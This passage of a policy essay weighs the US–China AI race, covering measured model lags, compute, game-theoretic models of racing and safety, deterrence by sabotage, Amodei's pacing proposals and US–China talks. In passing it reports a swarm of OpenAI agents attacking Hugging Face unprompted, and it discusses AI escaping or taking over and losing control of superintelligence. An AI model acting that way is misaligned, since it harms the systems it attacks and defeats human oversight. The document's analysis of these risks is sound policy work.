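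He also found basic mistakes. The Commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and confused ChatGPT, the product, with the models that run it. It called OpenAI "a closed model", though OpenAI is a company. It wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. The most serious mistake was in the main recommendation, where the Commission defined AGI both as AI that is "as good as or better than" people and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first kind might arrive years before the second, so Congress couldn't have told when the programme had succeeded.

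The Commission's defenders can argue that someone who muddles product names may still be right about the danger. A public plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now. Governments have to prepare for what a rival could do, because intentions can change faster than a country can build data centres. If D, the harm of the rival getting there first, is large enough, even a 10% chance that China will start a serious programme is worth preparing for.

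That is a good argument for watching China closely and protecting American labs, but it doesn't show that China was racing, as Helberg said it was. It also makes the technical mistakes more important, because to plan for what China could do, the Commission would have needed to estimate how many chips China could get, how large a model it could train with them, and how soon.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

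American governments have twice prepared for a rival's programme that turned out to be much smaller than they feared. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and it still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they kept the research small. American investigators found this out only in November 1944, when they captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. By then, most of the Manhattan Project had taken place without a serious competitor. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb, but almost everyone else stayed.

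Fear of a missile gap began after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The following year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead. It had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

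The estimate of 500 missiles described what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow gave them priority. The Commission's defenders recommend the same standard, which tends to produce large numbers because it assumes that the rival will do everything it can. People who raise the alarm may also gain from doing so. Kennedy wanted votes, and Altman wanted government money when he told officials in 2017 about a Chinese AGI project for which nobody could find evidence.

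The United States has also underestimated its rivals, so these cases don't show that fears of a rival are usually exaggerated. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA still thought that mid-1953 was the most likely date for one. Washington underestimated DeepSeek until January 2025. Direct evidence from captured papers and photographs corrected the mistakes about Germany and the missiles. Satellites can photograph Chinese data centres and power stations too, although they can't show what the chips inside are doing. But anyone can test the models that China releases.

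### How far behind Chinese models are

Testers usually measure the lead by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. The result depends on which models and tests they use.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, but the estimate compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

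The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. In July 2026, it reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this second result less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It had found a gap of six to ten months in 2025, so the Chinese companies seemed to be catching up on hacking.

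The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. DeepSeek's own test results suggested only two months. On mathematics competitions, V4 scored within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs from one computer language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On CAISI's overall scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and V4 about 800. That gives GPT-5.5 roughly twelve times better odds, so an eight-month lead can be a large one.

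CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but it chose its tests in advance and repeated one of DeepSeek's own to check that it was running the model properly. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, explains that a few tests, including the private ones, have a huge effect on CAISI's result. The private tests could make that result more reliable, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. Interconnects's better objection is that both CAISI and Epoch run models in a very simple setup, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that it was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

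Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7% in March 2026. This figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Arena's ratings are around 1,500 points, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means people preferred the American model about 56% of the time. They were judging ordinary answers to their own questions, so the ratings might barely reflect a difference in hacking or long research projects.

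| Measurement | What the testers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, March 2026 | The best American and Chinese models, by users' preferences | 2.7% of the rating |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models, on many tests | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |

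Small differences in score can change these lags by months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from 148 to 159, so Kimi could be behind GPT-5 or nearly level with the best American models of the day.

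In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user-facing software. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But The Decoder reported that British and American government testers had examined K3 together and found it far behind the leading American models at hacking. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted a very large gap on another index, Artificial Analysis, and wrote that no open model was yet in Fable's class.

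The July headlines were therefore wrong that one good release had ended the American lead. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Interconnects reports that the overall gap on Epoch's index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. So far the United States has kept its lead but has not widened it much.

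All these figures compare models that the public or the testers could use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back, which would make the true American lead longer than it looks. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which outsiders can't measure.

### Scores and computing power

*China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts China about six months behind the United States, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. The AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion in Chinese AI. These figures leave out much of the Chinese state's spending and what large companies pay for out of their own revenue. But Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, and the big American cloud companies spent almost three times that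 in the first quarter of 2026.

Extra computing power has diminishing returns, and better methods can partly replace it. Suppose that methods improve enough each year to cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of e. A developer with only 1/R of the leader's computing power could then match today's best model after

log R ÷ log e

years. If e is 3 and R is 16, that comes to about two and a half years. Since the real lag is closer to six months, Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways.

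The 16-fold figure is for whole countries, which is part of the answer. Much American computing power is used to serve customers, and several companies divide the rest. Chinese developers also seem to need much less computing power for a single model. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, while xAI used about 86 times as many for Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and scored slightly lower. The Grok estimate is speculative, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

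Chan describes how Chinese developers compete with American ones. They build models that use only some of their parts for each piece of text, and they store numbers less precisely to save memory. They can also learn from published research, so they can avoid repeating some of the leader's failed experiments. Some train on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, smuggle in chips or rent computing power abroad. Chan doesn't think distillation explains all of China's progress, since American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the Chinese papers.

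Some tests also make the gap look smaller than it is. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one of CAISI's mathematics competitions and V4 scored 97%, but GPT-5.5 couldn't have scored higher however much better it was. Tests measure what one copy of a model can do, so they don't measure the advantage a country gets from having more chips and running many more copies.

Whether the lead lasts will depend partly on how much China's progress relies on American technology. 80,000 Hours argues that China couldn't keep up without it. If so, the lag should grow as American companies crack down on distillation and officials on smuggling. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects it to reach as much as nine months. If the lag is still six months one year after distillation and smuggling end, China's own researchers deserve more credit for its progress, and tighter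 controls will do less than their supporters hope.

Chips will probably matter more in the long run. Chinese companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of that market before 2023. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their production of advanced chips fivefold within two years. But they can't buy the best chipmaking machines, so they use older ones, which waste more chips and make each chip more expensive. Chan expects American export controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term and possibly to speed up Chinese chipmaking later. If a Chinese developer matched the frontier with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips at a competitive cost, that would be good evidence that the controls had sped up Chinese chipmaking.

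### Whether a few months would matter

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead America would need to slow down safely. Qian writes that none of them had a clear answer, and that in practice they seemed to want as large a lead as possible.

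A small lead could be decisive if AI systems did the research. Better AI would then improve itself faster, and the country in front would pull away. In a simple version, a country's capability is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the number of months before its progress becomes explosive. A rival that is L months behind has τ + L months to go, so the leader is

(τ + L) ÷ τ = 1 + L/τ

times as capable. With a six-month lead, the leader is only 1.25 times as capable when it has two years to go, but seven times as capable when it has one month to go. If both countries instead improve by the same steady percentage each month, the ratio never changes and a six-month lead stays about as useful as it is now.

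America's extra chips would matter more in the first case, because America could use them to run many more AI researchers. CFR already thinks the gap may be widening as American companies use AI to speed up their work. But real progress can't follow the formula for long. New chips take time to make, some experiments can't be hurried, and a rival might steal the result. The leader would also have to turn its better AI into a way of defeating a country with nuclear weapons before that country caught up, and six months is a short time to do that, even with very good advice from the AI.

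Edelman thinks power comes from diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. On this view, a country gains less from a brilliant model that stays in a laboratory than from a decent one used in every factory. Suppose the benefit is model quality multiplied by the share of businesses that use the models well. A country whose models are 10% worse than its rival's still gets more out of AI if 30% of its businesses use them well and only 20% of its rival's do.

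China might do well in a contest over how widely AI is used. Its open models are cheap, and Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's for customer service. China also added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data centres face delays in connecting to the grid. Someone who thinks the contest is about diffusion can therefore still worry about China, but should want power lines and good open American models more than a secret AI project.

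The weakness of the diffusion view is that it treats AI like electricity or the computer, which businesses took decades to learn to use. Businesses might need to reorganise much less to use an AI that could do a whole job by itself. Edelman also makes an exception for a few narrow but important uses in national security.

Hacking is probably one of them. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to repair their systems with the best models before attackers get something similar. That time can be short. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A lead of a few months helps here but isn't decisive, because both sides eventually get the same abilities.

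How long individual companies keep their leads is an early test of whether AI-run research changes this. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 held the top score on its index for about a year from March 2023, but that no model since has led for much more than three months. If AI-run research makes small leads decisive, the first company to automate its research should stay in front for longer and longer, and the gap in scores with China should grow even if China stays the same number of months behind. The diffusion view predicts instead that the countries whose businesses adopt AI most widely will gain the most in productivity, whoever has the best model.

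Qian thinks better measurements won't be enough. Many people in Washington discount them because they suspect China has a hidden advantage. Qian argues that people with these suspicions often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, or assume a few impressive examples represent the whole country. Anyone who wants America to slow down only once its lead is large enough could at least say now how many months would be enough. Otherwise, a nine-month lead will probably feel as inadequate as a six-month one.

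## What racing does to safety and to the rival

A country with a lead of six or nine months could spend some of that time testing its models and learning to control them. Whether it would take that risk depends on what it expects the country behind it to do. Most arguments for an institution that can win the race assume that winning makes its own side safer. A short mathematical model shows how that assumption can be wrong.

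### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

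A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it about that chance of success. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore gains by cutting corners whenever

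s − d > (1 − e)s, or s > d/e.

The leader can afford safety of only d/e (or 1, if d/e is larger than that). If it were any more careful, the follower would overtake it with a more dangerous AI. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their calculation uses only the follower's enmity. If an American project were ahead of a Chinese one, its safety would therefore depend on how much Beijing feared an American victory. Trump's calls for technological dominance may make American AI less safe by increasing that fear, even if they have no effect on anyone's research.

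Knowing more about the competition also makes the race more dangerous. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and their capabilities could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and 67% when both teams know both. The average gap between two such teams is only a third, and a leader that knows its lead is small can't be very cautious without risking that lead. Public rankings that put Chinese companies a few months behind might likewise make American companies less cautious.

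### What a merger would do to the race

The model offers some support for a national project. Suppose an American company leads another American company by 0.1 and a Chinese developer by 0.2, and everyone's enmity is 0.5. The leader can sustain safety of only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, because its nearest competitor is the other American company. If the two American companies merge, the nearest competitor is the Chinese developer and safety rises to 0.4. If pooling their chips also extends their lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.6.

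But a government project might convince Beijing that Washington wanted a decisive advantage. If that raised China's enmity to 1, a lead of 0.3 would allow safety of only 0.3. If bureaucracy then cut the lead to 0.15, safety would fall to 0.15, lower than before the merger. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between nations, but a merger meant to beat China could easily damage that trust.

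In the model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't react to a near miss, and they can't negotiate with, steal from or sabotage each other. The model also assumes that caution always slows a team down, although in practice a careless release can delay a company more than testing would have. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. The model's numbers are therefore useful for seeing whether a change raises or lowers safety, but not for estimating the risk from any real project.

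*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* also gives a formula for a team's expected payoff before it knows who will win. This payoff is proportional to average safety, regardless of the number of teams or their enmity. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of their capabilities, the expected payoff is 0.25 each, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe. Even bitter enemies would therefore gain from an enforceable agreement to be careful.

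Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give another reason why racing may reduce safety. They borrow a model in which AI is safe as long as researchers know how to control systems at least as capable as those they have built. Racing gives researchers less time to learn how to control each generation of models before the next arrives. Rendall and colleagues, who include the same two philosophers, add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

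The best reply is that a country should race now and slow down later, when its models are dangerous enough for researchers to learn something useful from them. This makes sense only if the country does slow down, and an institution built to win might struggle to recognise the right moment.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept two premises of the case for racing and argue that they make racing self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, meaning one that could overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first.

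If China saw that an American project was about to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project first. It might use hackers or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could escape this danger only in three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. China might not know how far the project had got, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety work.

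Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because stopping Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead would give China more reason to attack. This complicates Harris and Harris's proposal to secure the labs before speeding them up.

Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about losing control of superintelligence. It could give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for other states to catch up or intervene. But methods of control that worked on one generation might fail on a much more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to invent new methods. The rapid improvement that would make winning so valuable would therefore also make an accident more likely and more destructive. A project that avoided both war and an accident would still leave a few Americans with overwhelming power over everyone else.

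Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did too. Their illustrative payoffs are below, with the American figure first. (For their table to match their explanation, one has to read the second player's payoff first.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

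Suppose that the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q. Holding back is better for the United States if

10q > 2q + (1 − q),

which is true whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Washington wouldn't need much trust in Beijing. But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, Washington would need to be more than 50% confident. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

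The main dispute is therefore about how good it would be to win. Katzke and Futerman have reason to choose a low figure, because the winner might already have suffered a war, an accident or the end of its democracy. An American official who thinks these dangers are exaggerated would choose a figure well above 10. That official could also reject the premise of a decisive military advantage and want only a general lead in technology. Katzke and Futerman say their argument doesn't apply to such a lead, so it does little to challenge ordinary support for American companies.

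*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more direct objection. In its model, states race however terrible the catastrophe would be. Suppose, for example, that whoever builds superintelligence has a chance r of causing a disaster that would do harm H to both the United States and China. If China is certain to build it, the United States faces an expected loss of rH whether it races or not. The risk of disaster therefore doesn't affect its choice, which depends only on the prize for winning.

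But if there is a chance q that China would stop when the United States did, stopping saves the United States an expected

q × r × H.

When the harm from a catastrophe (H) is large enough, even a small chance that the rival would stop (q) can outweigh the prize. Fear of catastrophe then restrains a government unless it sees almost no chance that its rival would stop.

Katzke and Futerman's example shows how this might change a decision. A government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance of disaster or Chinese domination if it doesn't. It considers all these outcomes equally bad, which amounts to an enmity of 1, so it builds. If inspections cut the 20% risk to 5%, it would stop. It might also stop if it thought domination was less bad than losing control. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, made a similar judgment when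 he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of attack might keep states from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If each major power can disable its rivals' most dangerous AI projects, for instance with cyberattacks, none has much reason to attempt a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

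Barnett and Scher describe how such a conflict could escalate from hacking to corrupting a rival's models and then to destroying data centres. They point to earlier sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea, though North Korea still got the bomb. These cases show that states will attack a technology they fear, but they are poor evidence for mutual deterrence, because the attackers weren't deterred and the targets could do little to retaliate in kind.

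For MAIM to be stable, according to Barnett and Scher, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. Let k be the chance that an attack would stop a project, A the harm that the attacker expects if the project succeeds, and W the expected cost of retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

kA > W.

Suppose A is 100 and W is 40, so a state attacks if it has more than a 40% chance of success. If its chance is 60% today but will fall to 30% once the rival moves its computers underground, it should attack before the move. A rival that strengthens its defences may therefore provoke the attack it fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn that sabotage could escalate and that deterrence becomes unstable when states harden their projects.

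A single government project at a site with its own power station would be easy for a rival to watch and fairly easy to attack. MAIM requires that vulnerability, though it would be a weakness for a country trying to win. Several companies with data centres in many places would be much harder to deter, since a rival might not know which one was training the dangerous model. Supporters of a guarded national project could not easily argue both that it would be safe from China and that China's ability to sabotage it would keep the peace.

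Wang wanted states to deter each other from monopolising the technology that he is now in charge of building as Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive now wants the leading companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

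He doesn't want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, in three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law forbids such agreements.
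- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The essay links to an open letter also titled "Pacing the Frontier." Amodei thinks calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

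Amodei's plan for China combines cooperation with pressure. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. But he insists that a slowdown mustn't let Beijing overtake. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against distillation.

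In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, Amodei wants to increase the lead over China and use the gain for safety. This works only if the restrictions increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase China's enmity. If the lead grows by half, from 0.2 to 0.3, and enmity also grows by half, from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

The New Indian Express makes a related objection, using a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 call for a pause. The model is apparently the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). It has two players and four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both want to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from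 losing control and how sure the players are that the prize exists.

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei is planning for a follower that races at full speed. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe makes the follower stop, but having fewer chips does not. Yet he spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. Chip controls could still gain time by slowing the follower, but showing Chinese engineers what went wrong at Hugging Face might do more to make China stop.

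In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. He also notices a tension between warning that AI could escape human control and assuming that a victorious America would control it.

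Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. A speed limit would help whichever company was ahead. This is a good reason to have a public agency set the pace, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

### Fourteen days or ninety

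*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Regulators could block dangerous training runs, internal uses and releases. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

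Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day wait is so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total.

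The proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days over six generations, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants but longer than most estimates of the American lead. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with their older models. Even so, Amodei can't ignore China. One company could adopt a short wait alone, but that would achieve little, and a wait long enough to matter might use up the whole lead unless Chinese companies waited too.

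Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Representative Greg Casar replied that the country needed a law banning AI too powerful to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's own participation may also be part of the problem. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful and responsible company leads others to copy its practices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that competitors do copy it, since Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too.

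*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two companies could keep to such a slowdown without a law. Each chooses its speed from moment to moment, and the danger grows as the leader's capability moves further beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both stable, so companies may keep doing whichever they already expect of each other. Faster safety research, more patience and greater danger all favour pacing. But companies may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as development possibly can.

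### Trump's refusal

Trump rejected the slowdown. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News, he put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and added that a leading country doesn't open its work to others.

Most measurements put the lead at four to eight months. But if Trump is right that it is more than a year, he has a weaker reason to refuse. A country that is 15 months ahead could spend three months on safety and still be a year ahead. His reasoning makes sense only if every month of the lead is valuable and extra safety is worth very little.

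The Chinese state newspaper Global Times didn't welcome Amodei's plan either, calling it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei had tied his offer of cooperation to keeping Chinese companies short of chips, so this reaction was predictable and doesn't show how China would respond to an offer without that condition.

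### The US–China dialogue

The two governments' talks on AI fall well short of negotiating a slowdown. At the September summit they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House promised another exchange by November, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took to mean the leaders' next meeting. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that neither side had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

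According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. The Chinese government objected and threatened countermeasures.

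Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer than the commitment Bessent described.

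Bessent's wording is vague. He said people should be involved in "any" military decision, but also that AI shouldn't act alone in "major" actions, a term that might not cover a single drone strike or a cyberattack. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved but has little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that the Chinese military wants AI in order to decide faster than its enemies.

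The agreement also doesn't slow the development of AI. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition and American labs needed to keep their lead. At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Still, an incident channel could be valuable if an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, because Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington hadn't ordered the attack.

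### Whether verification could remove the need to race

Suppose that Katzke and Futerman are wrong about the payoffs, and that a state which raced alone would get 12, compared with 10 if both held back. Without inspections, it would cheat. Now suppose that inspectors have a chance v of discovering the cheating early enough for the other side to start racing too, which leaves each with 1. Cheating is worth

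12(1 − v) + v = 12 − 11v,

which is less than 10 if v is above 2/11, or about 18%. Even fairly poor inspections would be enough. But if leaders think that winning alone is worth 100, v has to be above 91%. Bessent has said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", and Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. The more seriously leaders take such statements, the better the inspections have to be.

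Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a project to build superintelligence because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further checks. They accept that a treaty covering all AI would fail, because military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy, but they expect superintelligence projects to be easier to distinguish.

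It looks doubtful that countries could verify a limit on AI self-improvement when companies train frontier models to serve customers and then use the same models to develop better ones. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes. Amodei compares his speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, but satellites that can count missiles can't measure how fast AI is improving itself. The New Indian Express also mentions the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance.

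Governments could do something similar with AI by limiting only the largest training runs. This would miss some dangerous work, and Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient training, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

Inspectors inside the companies could learn much more, but so could any spies among them. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. An American evaluator with an employee's access to DeepSeek would learn its training methods, and a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic would learn Anthropic's. The two governments might accept inspectors from a neutral country, or equipment that reported only the size of a training run.

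Amodei's embedded evaluators would at least test such inspections inside American companies before anyone tried them between countries. If the evaluators can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping its 14-day promise, even though Anthropic has invited them in and wants to be believed, inspectors have little hope of checking a Chinese laboratory or a secret American one.
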